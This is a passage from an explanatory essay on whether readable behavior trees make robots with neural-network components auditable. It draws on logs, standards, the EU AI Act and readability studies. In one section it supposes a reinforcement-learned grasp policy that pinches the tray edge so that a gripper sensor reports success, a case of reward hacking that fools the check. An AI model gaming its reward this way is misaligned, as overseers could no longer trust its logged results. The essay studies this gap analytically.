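# Whether a readable behavior tree makes a system with learned components auditable

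## Behavior trees and the learned components inside them

A behavior tree is a control program for an agent, such as a robot or video-game character, laid out as a branching diagram. The branches end in named checks and actions, such as "Ball close?" and "Approach ball", and the nodes above them decide which runs next. Engineers often call behavior trees transparent because a person can follow the diagram without reading code. In many current systems, however, a neural network carries out some of these checks and actions, and the diagram shows only their names. That leaves open whether an outsider could audit such a system, meaning establish from evidence what it did, why, and whether it met its specification.

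Game programmers invented behavior trees. Credit is hard to assign because the early ideas spread through conference talks and half-documented blog posts, but *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins et al., 2020) singles out Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern's work on a dialogue game and Damian Isla's work on the shooter *Halo 2*. In 2012, two robotics groups independently adopted behavior trees, one for grasping with a robot arm and the other for flying unmanned aircraft. By 2020, the developers of ROS, the main open-source platform for robot software, had made behavior trees the primary way to customize its navigation system (Ghzouli, Berger et al., *Behavior Trees in Action*, 2020).

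### How a tree runs

Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) explains the basic rules of behavior trees in a few pages. The root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick at a fixed frequency. Nodes pass the tick downward, and a node runs only if a tick reaches it. It then returns one of three statuses to its parent: Success if it has achieved its goal, Failure if it cannot, and Running if it is still working.

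The leaves of the tree are conditions and actions. A condition tests something about the world and returns Success or Failure at once, never Running. An action does something, such as moving an arm, and may need many ticks to finish.

Behavior trees rely mainly on two kinds of inner node, sequences and fallbacks. A sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that does not succeed, and returns that child's status, Failure or Running. It returns Success only when every child has succeeded, so it suits steps that depend on one another. A fallback also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops at the first one that does not fail and returns Failure only when all of them have failed. Designers use it for alternative ways of doing the same thing, in order of preference. Parallel nodes tick all their children and succeed once a set number have succeeded. Decorators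 have a single child and change its status or limit its ticks, for example by allowing it three tries.

A behavior tree can react to unexpected changes because every tick starts again at the root. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a robot carrying a ball to a bin. If someone takes the ball from its gripper and drops it on the floor, the condition "Ball close?", which had been returning Success, returns Failure on the next tick. The tick then goes to "Approach ball" instead of reaching "Approach bin", and the robot turns round without anyone having programmed a special transition for losing the ball.

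When constant rechecking is a nuisance, designers can use a sequence with memory, which skips children that have already finished. The memory clears when the whole sequence ends in Success or Failure. Colledanchise and Ögren advise using one only where unexpected events are unlikely to undo the finished steps.

Statuses carry very little information, so nodes exchange anything more through a blackboard, a shared memory that any node can read or write. Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* (2021) describes a robot searching a house for fruit. When a condition node detects an apple, it writes this to the blackboard, and a later "Speak" action reads the entry and announces the apple. The drawing of the tree need not show these reads and writes.

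Sprague and Ögren (2018) state the rules mathematically in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*. A tree consists of a time step and two functions of the system's complete state x. The function f gives the next state, so that x(k+1) = f(x(k)), and r gives the status. The function r divides all possible states into a Running region R, a Success region S and a Failure region F. A sequence of trees T₁ and T₂ uses f₂ and r₂ when x is in S₁, and f₁ and r₁ otherwise. A fallback follows the same rule with F₁ in place of S₁. Because a single leaf is also a tree, these two rules can define sequences and fallbacks of any size.

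The rules apply in the same way whether a programmer wrote the functions f and r or a training run produced them, so a designer can put a neural network at any leaf without changing the diagram.

### Where learning comes in

The simplest place for a learned component is in a condition. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that screws caps onto chemistry vials, where a loose cap could expose someone to toxic material. After the arm has set a cap on a vial, a condition checks whether the cap is straight. It uses three trained models, one for camera images, one for force and torque readings from the wrist, and one for touch data from the fingers. The condition combines their votes using hand-chosen weights and returns Success if the weighted vote reaches 0.5.

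The image model was right in 98.8% of cases on its test data and in 88% of 50 trials on the robot. A touch model that judged whether a cap was fully tightened fell from 98% to 76%, mostly because it passed vials that were not properly closed. These trials were hard by design (about half were deliberate failures, some by only a few millimetres), so they don't indicate the error rate in routine lab work. Still, the gap is large, and a reader of the tree would see the same node with the same name in both settings. The vote is meant to compensate for such errors, and the complete cap-mounting skill succeeded in 94% of its 50 trials.

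Actions can also be learned, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Researchers proposed replacing a hand-written action leaf with a reinforcement-learned policy years ago, and they are still developing the idea. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) defines a node as a policy, which turns the current state into motor commands, together with a function that returns the node's status. Its example is a forklift whose whole tree fails and triggers an emergency stop if the condition "Safe" does not hold.

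On physical robots, designers can also train the policy on recordings of people doing the task, which is called imitation learning. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) did this for a two-armed robot that went through the steps of making a smoothie, with plastic-style food replicas as fruit and a blender left unpowered for safety. People steered the arms through each step, 400 times for putting in a strawberry and 200 times for closing the lid. The group trained two kinds of policy on the recordings and gave each action leaf whichever succeeded more often. A policy appears in the tree as a named action leaf, however it was trained.

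*CABTO* (2026), a method for linking behavior trees to robot skills, describes every action twice, once by its intended effect (h) and once by the effect its control policy actually has (π). Each description lists the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. In a well-designed system, the two descriptions should agree. A leaf's name, such as "Insert strawberry", refers to the intended effect h, while training produces the actual effect π.

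The third way to include a learned component is to use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text together and answers questions about them. The smoothie robot uses one instead of a purpose-built strawberry detector. After each action, the model receives one picture from before and one from after, and classifies the statement in the condition's name, such as IsStrawberryInBlender, as true or false. Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, go further and let conditions be free-form sentences, which a model process inserts into its prompt and checks against camera images. They tried this in a real café setting. In such systems, the condition's wording is an input to the model, so rephrasing it could change what the robot does. On the vial robot, the label is only a note for human readers, and an engineer could rename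 the node without changing the robot's behavior.

Finally, a model can write the tree itself. In the café system, the same kind of model that checks the conditions also writes them. Suzuki and colleagues give a language model a minimal instruction, such as "Make a cocktail", and have it draft a tree and list questions about anything uncertain. Other language-model agents answer the questions they can, a person answers the rest, and the model revises its draft. This reduced the number of answers people had to give by about 27%. The output is an ordinary tree in a standard file format, limited to a fixed set of node types, and anyone can read it. But the generation process is random, so another run can produce a different tree. The group generated three trees under each experimental condition and had to measure the variation between runs to tell whether the agents' answers had any effect.

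On the smoothie robot, one model wrote the tree, another evaluates its conditions, and trained policies carry out its physical actions. The conventional programming that remains is mostly the rules for ticks and statuses. The tree pairs each action with a check, allows three attempts, and calls a staff member if all three fail. According to the group's failure analysis, the weakest action leaf limits the system, not the planner that wrote the tree.

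### A robot that picks up a screw

A smaller tree makes the consequences easier to follow. The robot in it is an invention, and so are its numbers.

```
Fallback
├── Sequence with memory
│   ├── Screw visible?    condition: neural detector
│   ├── Grasp screw       action: learned policy
│   └── Screw held?       condition: gripper sensor
└── Ask for help          action: ordinary code
```

"Screw visible?" sends the robot's camera image of a tray to a neural detector and returns Success if the detector reports a screw. "Grasp screw" is a learned policy that chooses among eight grasps and uses each equally often. It returns Running while the arm moves and Success when the motion is over, whether or not the fingers have closed on anything. The next node, "Screw held?", therefore checks a sensor in the gripper. If any of the three fails, the fallback moves on to "Ask for help", which sends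 a message to a technician and returns Success once the message has gone out. The sequence needs its memory because the gripper covers the screw as it comes down. Without memory, the next tick would run the detector again, the detector would find no screw, and the robot would break off a good grasp.

A screw is present in 90% of attempts. The detector reports a screw in 95% of those attempts and in 10% of the attempts where the tray is empty.

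Suppose the screw is there, the detector finds it and the grasp works. With one tick a second, the execution record, which is the log of the nodes that ran and the statuses they returned, looks like this:

```
0 s   Screw visible?  Success
      Grasp screw     Running
      Sequence        Running
      Fallback        Running
1 s   Grasp screw     Running
      Sequence        Running
      Fallback        Running
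2 s   Grasp screw     Success
      Screw held?     Success
      Sequence        Success
      Fallback        Success
```

At 0 seconds the tick goes from the fallback to the sequence and then to the detector. The detector returns Success, so the sequence ticks the grasp. At 1 second the sequence, which has memory, skips the detector. At 2 seconds the motion ends, the sensor confirms the screw, and Success passes up to the root. "Ask for help" never receives a tick, so it does not appear in the log. The log holds only times, names and statuses, so any of the eight grasps could have produced these lines.

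Now an attempt that fails:

```
0 s   Screw visible?  Failure
      Sequence        Failure
      Ask for help    Success
      Fallback        Success
```

The detector reports no screw, so the sequence stops at its first child and the fallback moves on to the branch that calls the technician. The root returns Success here too, although the robot has picked up nothing, because a fallback succeeds as soon as one of its children does. A success rate computed from root statuses would therefore be 100%.

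When "Screw visible?" returns Failure, the log contains the same four lines whether the tray was empty or the detector missed a screw. Over 1,000 attempts, the tray should contain a screw in 900, of which the detector finds 855 and misses 45. In the 100 attempts with an empty tray, it wrongly reports a screw 10 times and correctly reports none 90 times. "Screw visible?" therefore returns Failure 135 times, and in 45 of those, or one in three, the tray contains a screw.

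### The case for calling trees transparent

Colledanchise and Ögren count human readability among the advantages of behavior trees and credit it to their "tree structure and modularity". They are comparing trees with finite state machines, the older way of organizing a robot's tasks, in which the agent is always in one state and arrows lead from there to the others. Reacting to surprises takes many arrows, up to n(n−1) for n states, and each is a one-way jump. In a tree, control always returns to the parent, as a function in a computer program returns to the line that called it, so one can read a branch without knowing what will happen after it. The engineers of a self-driving truck project led by the manufacturer Scania liked trees partly for their readability.

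Iovino and colleagues go much further in their survey. They name transparency as one of the key characteristics that have made trees useful for robot arms, and they expect it to help with safety as well. They argue that training one network to do an entire task will not work for many problems, either because there are too many situations to explore or because nobody can explain the result or guarantee that it is safe. A tree could address both difficulties if learning methods improved its individual nodes while the structure around them stayed in place.

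The strongest version of this claim is reasonable. The tree confines each network to a small, named job and fixes when that job starts and what happens after it succeeds or fails. The log then records what happened in words that people chose, whereas a single large network that turns camera images into motor commands provides no such record. An engineer can test a doubtful leaf separately or replace it. Sprague and Ögren prove that, under certain conditions, the surrounding tree can keep a system safe and get it to its goal even when the learned part is unreliable. More recent work on robots and language models largely takes the claim for granted. Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025), for example, credit trees with "a transparent and extensible execution flow" in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*.

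Much of this is reputation, though. The survey describes trees as "widely believed" to provide good explainability, and Ghzouli and colleagues write of a "purportedly easy-to-understand" structure. Some experiments have tested whether readers do understand trees.

In the textbook, Colledanchise and Ögren write that a drawing of a tree makes the switching between tasks plain but does not show when an action returns Success or Failure. This gap exists even without learned components. If a door is already unlocked, one programmer might have "Unlock door" return Success immediately, while another might have the robot turn the key, find that it will go no further, and return Failure. Their remedy is to add an explicit condition, "Door unlocked?", beside the action. The screw robot has such a check, "Screw held?", which works because a gripper sensor is simple enough to trust. "Screw visible?"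 is also a condition, so it is already explicit by the textbook's standard, but what it returns depends on a detector that misses one screw in twenty.

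## Readable, explainable and auditable as separate properties

Anyone who knows the rules for sequences and fallbacks can see from the screw robot's tree that the robot asks for help when "Screw visible?" returns Failure. That makes the tree readable, meaning that a person can tell from it what it prescribes. A system is explainable if it can give an understandable reason for something it did, such as "I called you because the tray was empty". Whether it is auditable depends on the evidence available to someone independent of its builders.

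In ordinary use, "transparent" covers all three properties, and the technical literature hasn't settled on one meaning either. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, whose drafters had to write their own definition. They define transparency as the transfer of honest information, neither false nor deceptive, that bears on the causes of a system's behavior and is meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of this that non-experts can use. More commonly, a system is called explainable if people can understand its reasons, whether or not those reasons are true. It is simplest to keep this looser sense and call an explanation faithful only when it names the actual causes of the behavior.

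### Cases that pull the properties apart

Suppose a factory runs the screw robot but doesn't save its log. A technician comes in at eight, finds a help message from three in the morning, and learns that the night shift has since refilled the tray. She can read the behavior tree, and it shows that the detector may have reported no screw, or the arm may have closed on nothing and the gripper sensor detected this. She has no evidence to tell her which happened.

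Saving the log would help if it lasts long enough. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) argues for fitting robots with something like an aircraft's flight recorder, but notes that such recorders overwrite their oldest data. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. If the robot's recorder held only 30 seconds, the technician would have had to arrive no later than 30 seconds after three o'clock.

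Another company builds its screw-picking robot without a behavior tree, using one large network whose workings nobody can follow. It keeps complete records of every attempt and has a simulator that can replay them. An outside auditor can rerun the three o'clock attempt, adding a screw to the tray or changing the lighting to see whether the robot still gives up. She can also simulate ten thousand other trays and count how often the robot breaks a stated rule, such as a limit on how hard it may press. She can therefore find out a good deal about what the system did and whether it met its specification, even though it isn't readable.

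How much an auditor can learn from this kind of testing depends on what she wants to know. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, in which an auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and that the outputs reflect how the system would really behave. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, agree that queries are useful but argue that no finite number of them can guarantee anything about untried inputs without further assumptions. These positions are compatible. Ten thousand simulated trays are good evidence about similar trays, but poor evidence about a screw whose shape the simulator doesn't include. With a robot, the simulator may also get the physics of a slipping screw wrong,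 in which case the results don't show how the real robot would behave.

An explanation can be fluent and false. If the original robot had a speech module that turned its log into sentences, it would announce "I called you because there was no screw in the tray" whenever "Screw visible?" returned Failure. This explanation fits the log, but one in three of these announcements would be false because the detector had missed a screw, and the false ones would sound exactly like the true ones. If the robot instead said "because my detector reported no screw", the explanation would always be true, but it wouldn't explain why the detector reported none.

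Replacing the speech module with a language model could make matters worse. Casper and colleagues note that generative language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to be faithful to the reasoning behind them. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation features made people over-confident in a model, so a robot that explains itself badly may be worse for its supervisor than one that gives no explanation.

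### What an auditor has to find out

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) draws on auditing practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance to design audits that a company can run on its own AI systems before launch. The paper quotes a definition of a software audit from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, as an "independent evaluation of conformance" to criteria such as specifications and standards. An audit therefore needs something to compare the system's behavior with. It also needs traceability, meaning that an auditor can trace each requirement to the part of the design that should meet it. The paper also adopts failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers list the ways a design could fail before it does.

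In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with role-playing volunteers, one of whom wore a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the victim and the witnesses, studied the robot's logged data, and tried to work out what had happened, why, and what changes would prevent a repeat. Explaining the accident isn't enough to prevent another, because investigators must also know which part to change and how the changed system will behave in situations that haven't come up yet.

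Casper and colleagues' complaints about black-box audits cover much of the same ground. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't study a system's components separately, can't get reliable explanations of its decisions, and can't rule out failures on untested inputs. None of these works gives the following list in this form, but together they lead to four questions:

1. Which component was responsible?
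2. Why did it give that output?
3. Did the behavior meet the specification?
4. What would the system do in cases nobody has seen yet?

A behavior tree looks most useful for finding the responsible component, because an auditor who reads it at least knows that there is a detector to test. Even for this purpose, its log can be misleading. Suppose "Screw visible?" returns Success, "Grasp screw" returns Success and "Screw held?" returns Failure. The only failure comes from the gripper sensor, which was correct. Either the grasp went wrong or the detector reported a screw in an empty tray, and the log is the same in both cases.

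The auditor needs more than the tree to find out why the detector gave its output. Casper and colleagues distinguish white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect a network's weights and internal activity, from outside-the-box access, which covers information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. By their classification, the tree is outside-the-box information. If a builder hands over the tree and lets the auditor run the robot, the structure is well documented, but the auditor still has only black-box access to every network in it.

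Raji and colleagues discuss a practical difficulty with the word "independent" in the IEEE's definition. A company's own auditors can see intermediate models and training data, but they share an interest with the people they are auditing. Outside auditors don't, but they can often see only the model's outputs, because companies protect the rest as trade secrets. Casper and colleagues think outsiders could have deeper access without leaks. They suggest tools that let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the model, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Until a builder agrees to such access, outside auditors may be unable to audit its system even if it is auditable in principle.

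### What standards and laws require

The P7001 draft treats transparency as something that different people need in different forms. It names five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a separate score from 0 to 5 for each. In shortened form, these are the requirements that Winfield and colleagues give for robots and two of the groups:

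| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualization or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
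| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

The screw robot could reach level 3 for users, with a manual based on its tree and a truthful version of its speech module. It scores zero for accident investigators. It logs its high-level decisions, as level 3 requires, but the levels are cumulative, and it lacks the records of its surroundings and of its sensor and motor data that the lower levels require. Winfield and colleagues expect such differences, because a system's level for one group doesn't determine its level for another. They also warn that "compliant with P7001" is misleading on its own, because a system can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group. The final standard (IEEE, 2022) also has five levels for each group.

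Whether a robot needs to log its reasons depends partly on whether it learns. Winfield and colleagues use the example of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner and decide that it can do without level 4 because it has only a few behaviors and doesn't learn. By that reasoning, a robot with learned leaves should meet level 4. But it isn't obvious what would count as a reason. "Ask for help ran because 'Screw visible?' returned Failure" is a reason of a sort, and the tree supplies it without extra work. It is much harder to log why the detector returned Failure. The drafters left open whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts and still not understand the behavior that emerges from them.

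In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka suggested that robots carry an "ethical black box", a recorder that stores internal states as well as sensor data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with an explicit module for ethical reasoning, and claims that the recorded states would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the states represent something a person can interpret, such as a rule or a predicted injury. The internal states of a neural detector are long lists of numbers, and an investigator could have all of them and still not know why it missed the screw. The recorder is still useful for establishing what happened, and *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes a draft open standard for one.

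Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU's AI Act is a law, and three of its articles are relevant to audits of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* (European Commission edition) requires these systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they functioned and identify risks. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires enough transparency for deployers, the organizations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* (European Commission edition) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and stop it safely.

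If the screw robot counted as high-risk, its log might already satisfy Article 12, since a list of ticks and statuses is a record of events. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input that led to a match. Article 14 would be harder to satisfy with a tree alone, because without the detector's error rates, a supervisor can't know how often "Screw visible? Failure" means the tray is empty.

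*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual system-level logs do not satisfy Article 12 wherever people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from muddled roles, delegation or oversight. Regulators may not adopt this proposed reading of the law, but the screw robot illustrates the problem, since its log would look the same whether or not a technician read the call for help.

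None of the three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking conformity were late. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that falls under the product-safety laws in Annex I.

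Many robots may never come under these duties. The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", one of the grounds for classing an AI system as high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Automation, convenience and quality control unrelated to safety don't count, and being inside a regulated product isn't enough. The screw detector would probably fall outside this definition, though a check for loose caps on vials of toxic material might qualify, depending on what the provider says the check is for. The Omnibus also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, so a robot maker can't determine its duties from the AI Act alone.

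### The tree as specification and as controller

A behavior tree is usually the controller, the program that selects which leaf runs at each tick. It also sets out what should happen, step by step, in words that a customer can check. But an audit that used the tree as its specification would be checking the controller against itself.

A behavior tree can specify what a robot should do without controlling it. An engineer could train a single network to copy the screw robot's behavior, delete the tree program and keep the diagram in the manual. The diagram would still describe what should happen, but the tree would no longer select the robot's actions. The smoothie robot is nearly the opposite case. Its tree controls the robot, but a language model wrote the tree, and the person who asked for it specified only the drink and a few details.

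Where the tree is the controller, checking the robot's behavior against the tree is more or less checking the program against itself. Barring a bug in the code that sends the ticks, the robot always runs its leaves in the order the tree lays down. If the detector misses a screw, the robot does what the tree prescribes after a Failure, even though it hasn't met the requirement "pick up every screw in the tray". The auditor therefore needs a specification from outside the tree to judge the behavior against, such as a customer's requirement or a safety rule.

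The gap can be widest at a leaf trained by reinforcement learning. The designer labels the leaf "Grasp screw" and separately chooses a reward. Suppose the policy earns a point whenever the gripper sensor detects something between the fingers. It could learn to pinch the raised edge of the tray. "Screw held?" would return Success because the sensor reacts to any object, and the log would match that of a good attempt. The tree would accurately state what the designer wanted and would have selected the right leaves in the right order, but it would not describe the policy, because the policy learned from the reward, not the label. *CABTO*'s paired descriptions of each action allow for this kind of mismatch.

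Raji and colleagues describe a similar gap in AI systems generally. A system's behavior in use can differ significantly from its designers' idealized picture of it, for example because real-world data don't resemble the training data. Learned components also make requirements harder to trace. An auditor can follow the requirement "pick up the screw" through the tree to the leaf "Grasp screw" but no further, because the leaf runs a network whose weights Raji and colleagues consider difficult to interpret, let alone relate to requirements.

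### The argument from a readable tree to an auditable system

People who call a system with learned components auditable because its behavior tree is transparent rarely spell out the steps. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who look at the tree understand what it prescribes.
2. The tree and the execution record together explain what happened.
3. The tree fixes the behavior that matters.
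4. The labels describe what the leaves do.
5. Therefore, the system is auditable.

The following sections test the four premises in turn, since each needs a different kind of evidence. Experiments with readers can show whether people understand trees. But every reader could understand a tree perfectly while the detector missed half the screws, which only tests of the detector would reveal.

A doubtful premise matters less when the leaves are hand-written. An auditor who suspects that "Unlock door" does something odd when the door is already unlocked can read the code. If the leaf is learned, she will find only weights, so she has to rely much more on the label and the log, or get other evidence.

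Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the builder also kept the execution record and showed it to an outsider, and someone supplied a specification that didn't merely restate the tree. An audit may still be possible when a premise is false. The robot with the single large network had no tree to read, but its auditor still made considerable progress with complete records and a simulator.

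## What makes a tree easy or hard to read

How well people understand a behavior tree depends on both the reader and the tree. *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) calls a control program readable if its visual structure corresponds closely to the behavior it produces. The idea comes from a 1968 letter by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra against the "go to" statement, which lets a program jump from one line to any other. Dijkstra thought people were bad at picturing processes that unfold in time, so a program's text should follow the order of events as closely as possible.

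Several features help make behavior trees readable by this definition. Their rules are local, a person can read each branch by itself, and there are no arrows to follow because a node's position determines when it runs.

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) claims that readability makes it possible to analyze and validate a tree, and that this is a strong advantage over black-box designs such as neural networks. The claim compares trees with networks, so it doesn't show much about a tree with networks in its leaves.

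### The screw robot as a state machine

The usual alternative is a finite state machine. For the screw robot, it could look like this:

```
Look for screw   screw reported   → Grasp screw
                 none reported    → Ask for help
Grasp screw      motion over      → Check grip
                 motion failed    → Ask for help
Check grip       screw held       → Done
                 nothing held     → Ask for help
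Ask for help     message sent     → Done
```

The machine has five nodes, counting "Done", and seven arrows, while the tree has six nodes and five connecting lines. At this size they are about equally easy to read, though a newcomer might prefer the machine because its arrows show what comes next.

Now suppose the robot must stop whenever someone reaches into the tray. The engineer adds a sequence at the root of the tree, with the condition "Tray clear of hands?" as its first child and the old tree as its second. That takes two nodes and two lines, and because every tick starts at the root, the robot checks the tray throughout the task. The state machine needs a "Paused" state, an arrow to it from each of the four working states, and an arrow back. With 40 working states, it would need 41 new arrows, while the tree would still need only two nodes and two lines.

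The arrow back does show where the robot will resume, though. If it leads to "Look for screw", the robot will look again once the hand has gone. In the tree, the robot's next step depends on the sequence's memory. Under the textbook's rule, that memory clears only when the sequence ends in Success or Failure, so after an interruption the robot would resume its grasp without looking again, even if the hand had taken the screw. A software library could just as reasonably clear the memory after an interruption. Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues (2024) wrote a formal definition of how robots' trees run because other works treat many features incompletely or inconsistently. A reader may also need to know which library runs a tree to read its drawing correctly.

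### Measuring readability

Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on a larger task in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*. They programmed a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base to fetch a cube from one table and deliver it to another. They built a tree and a state machine from the same low-level skills. Both could recover from failures, and the robot behaved similarly under each. They then added recharging and docking, and later changed the task to finding and fetching five cubes.

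They used two counts to measure readability. "Graphical elements" counts every node and connection in the drawing, and "active elements" counts only those a designer can manipulate. In a tree, only the nodes are active, because a node's line moves with it, while in a state machine every transition is active too.

| Task | Graphical elements: tree | Graphical elements: state machine | Active elements: tree | Active elements: state machine |
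|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one cube | 27 | 24 | 14 | 24 |
| Also recharge | 35 | 32 | 18 | 32 |
| Also dock | 41 | 38 | 21 | 38 |
| Find and fetch five cubes, then dock | 153 | 114 | 77 | 114 |
| Also recharge | 159 | 140 | 80 | 140 |

The tree is a larger drawing than the state machine in every row. But it has fewer active elements, and it grows more slowly when the designer adds something that every other part of the task must respond to. Adding recharging to the five-cube task took 6 new graphical elements in the tree and 26 in the state machine.

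A behavior tree of this kind with M actions also has about M conditions, M fallbacks and M/2 sequences, for a total of about 3.5M nodes. Counting the lines that connect the nodes, the tree has about 7M − 1 elements. The state machine has about 5M + 4 elements, plus M − 1 transitions for each state, such as recharging, that the robot must be able to enter from every other state.

The count of active elements is a reasonable measure of editing work but a less convincing measure of readability, because a reader has to follow the lines in a tree just as they follow the arrows in a state machine. The tree's lines are probably easier to follow because they don't cross, and a reader can collapse a whole subtree into a single node, but neither count reflects these advantages.

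Iovino and colleagues write that readability is hard to quantify and often subjective, and that counting elements isn't really a metric for it. They think state machines are more intuitive at first, because the arrows leaving the current state show everything the robot can do next. In a tree, any tick can interrupt the current action and send control to another branch, so they expect operators to need more training. Software that colors the running, successful and failed nodes during execution helps, though more for someone watching the robot than for someone who has only the printed tree.

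Another measure, cyclomatic complexity, comes from software engineering. For a state machine, it equals the number of arrows plus end points, minus the number of nodes, plus one. The state machines in the comparison score between 14 and 92, while every tree scores 1. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) concludes that trees are "optimally modular" within a particular class of control structures. But the measure can't distinguish a clear tree from a confusing one, because all trees get the same score.

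Counting nodes doesn't always show how hard a tree is to read either. Iovino and colleagues show two trees for delivering a cube that contain the same nodes in a different order. In the working tree, the robot checks that it is holding the cube before it checks that it is at the delivery table. In the other, it checks its location first, so it drives to the delivery table empty-handed. It then sets off to fetch the cube, but as soon as it moves, "Robot-At delivery?" returns Failure and it turns back. It repeats this forever unless something limits the number of ticks. Both trees have the same size and complexity score, but a reader has to imagine several ticks in succession to see the fault. Dijkstra wanted a program's layout to spare people this kind of mental work.

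### What a tree can do without memory

A plain tree is readable partly because it stores nothing between ticks, and Biggar and colleagues worked out how this limits what it can do. They treat leaves as black boxes, so the tree can use only the statuses the leaves return. The input x is the combination of statuses available at one tick. In general, a control program's action can depend on the whole history of inputs, f(x₀, …, xₙ). They call a program reactive if its action depends only on the latest input, that is, if f(x₀, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ) for some rule r.

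A tree made only of ordinary sequences and fallbacks is always reactive, since each tick starts from the root with no record of earlier ones. Biggar and colleagues prove that such trees can also express every reactive program. State machines can express more, because their current state carries information about the past.

Suppose the screw robot's owner wants it to shake the tray the first time it sees no screw and call the technician the second time. A plain tree can't do this if every leaf returns the same status both times, because the same input always leads it to the same action.

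Biggar and colleagues show that a behavior tree that can store a value and read it later can do anything a state machine can. Their tree has one branch for each state of the machine. Each branch checks whether the variable v holds its state's number, and if so, carries out that state's action and writes the next state's number to v. The result is a valid behavior tree with almost none of the features that make trees readable. The order of the branches carries no meaning, no branch can be understood alone, and the drawing doesn't show which action can follow which. Biggar and colleagues recommend drawing the state machine instead.

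They compare this with a 1966 theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini, which shows that programmers can replace every "go to" with loops, if-statements and extra variables. The computer scientist Donald Knuth objected that such mechanical rewriting removes the jumps but also destroys the program's structure.

Biggar and colleagues prove that sequences and fallbacks with memory let a tree express more than a plain tree can but less than a state machine can. These nodes have their own symbol in the drawing, so a reader at least knows that the node's behavior depends on what happened earlier.

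Conditions can also depend on the past, which is harder to see in the drawing. One of their examples is the rule "if have opened door, walk through". Someone who sees the robot in front of an open door can't predict what it will do without knowing who opened the door. "If door open, walk through" avoids this problem, but it is a different rule and may not be what the designer wants. Their theorem shows that a tree needs some dependence on the past to match a state machine. They separately claim that this dependence makes trees harder to read, and support the claim with examples and analogies rather than tests on readers. The effect also depends on the case, and they accept that a condition on the robot's "mode" may be perfectly readable if the mode is a physical switch on its side.

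Even simple tasks can require stored information. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that recharges when its battery falls below 10%. With only that condition, the robot would stop charging at 10%, soon drop below it again, and keep switching back and forth. The paper adds a variable to prevent this.

### Behavior that the drawing leaves out

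Suppose the technician complains that the screw robot sends her the same message every few seconds until she refills the tray. A programmer adds a flag called "help requested" to the blackboard. "Ask for help" sets the flag when it sends a message, and while the flag is set, it returns Success without sending another. To keep the arm still while the technician's hands are in the tray, the programmer also makes "Screw visible?" return Failure while the flag is set, without running the detector. The technician presses a button to clear the flag.

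The drawing of the tree hasn't changed. One night, the technician refills the tray but forgets to press the button. On every attempt, the robot logs the same four lines as when the tray is empty or the detector misses a screw, beginning with a Failure from "Screw visible?". The robot has neither looked for a screw nor sent a message, but anyone reading the tree would conclude that it had done both and seen no screw. Even a perfect detector wouldn't help, because the robot isn't using its detector.

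The programmer could have put the flag in the tree:

```
Fallback
├── Help requested?       condition: reads the flag
├── Sequence with memory
│   ├── Screw visible?
│   ├── Grasp screw
│   └── Screw held?
└── Ask for help          action: sends message, sets the flag
```

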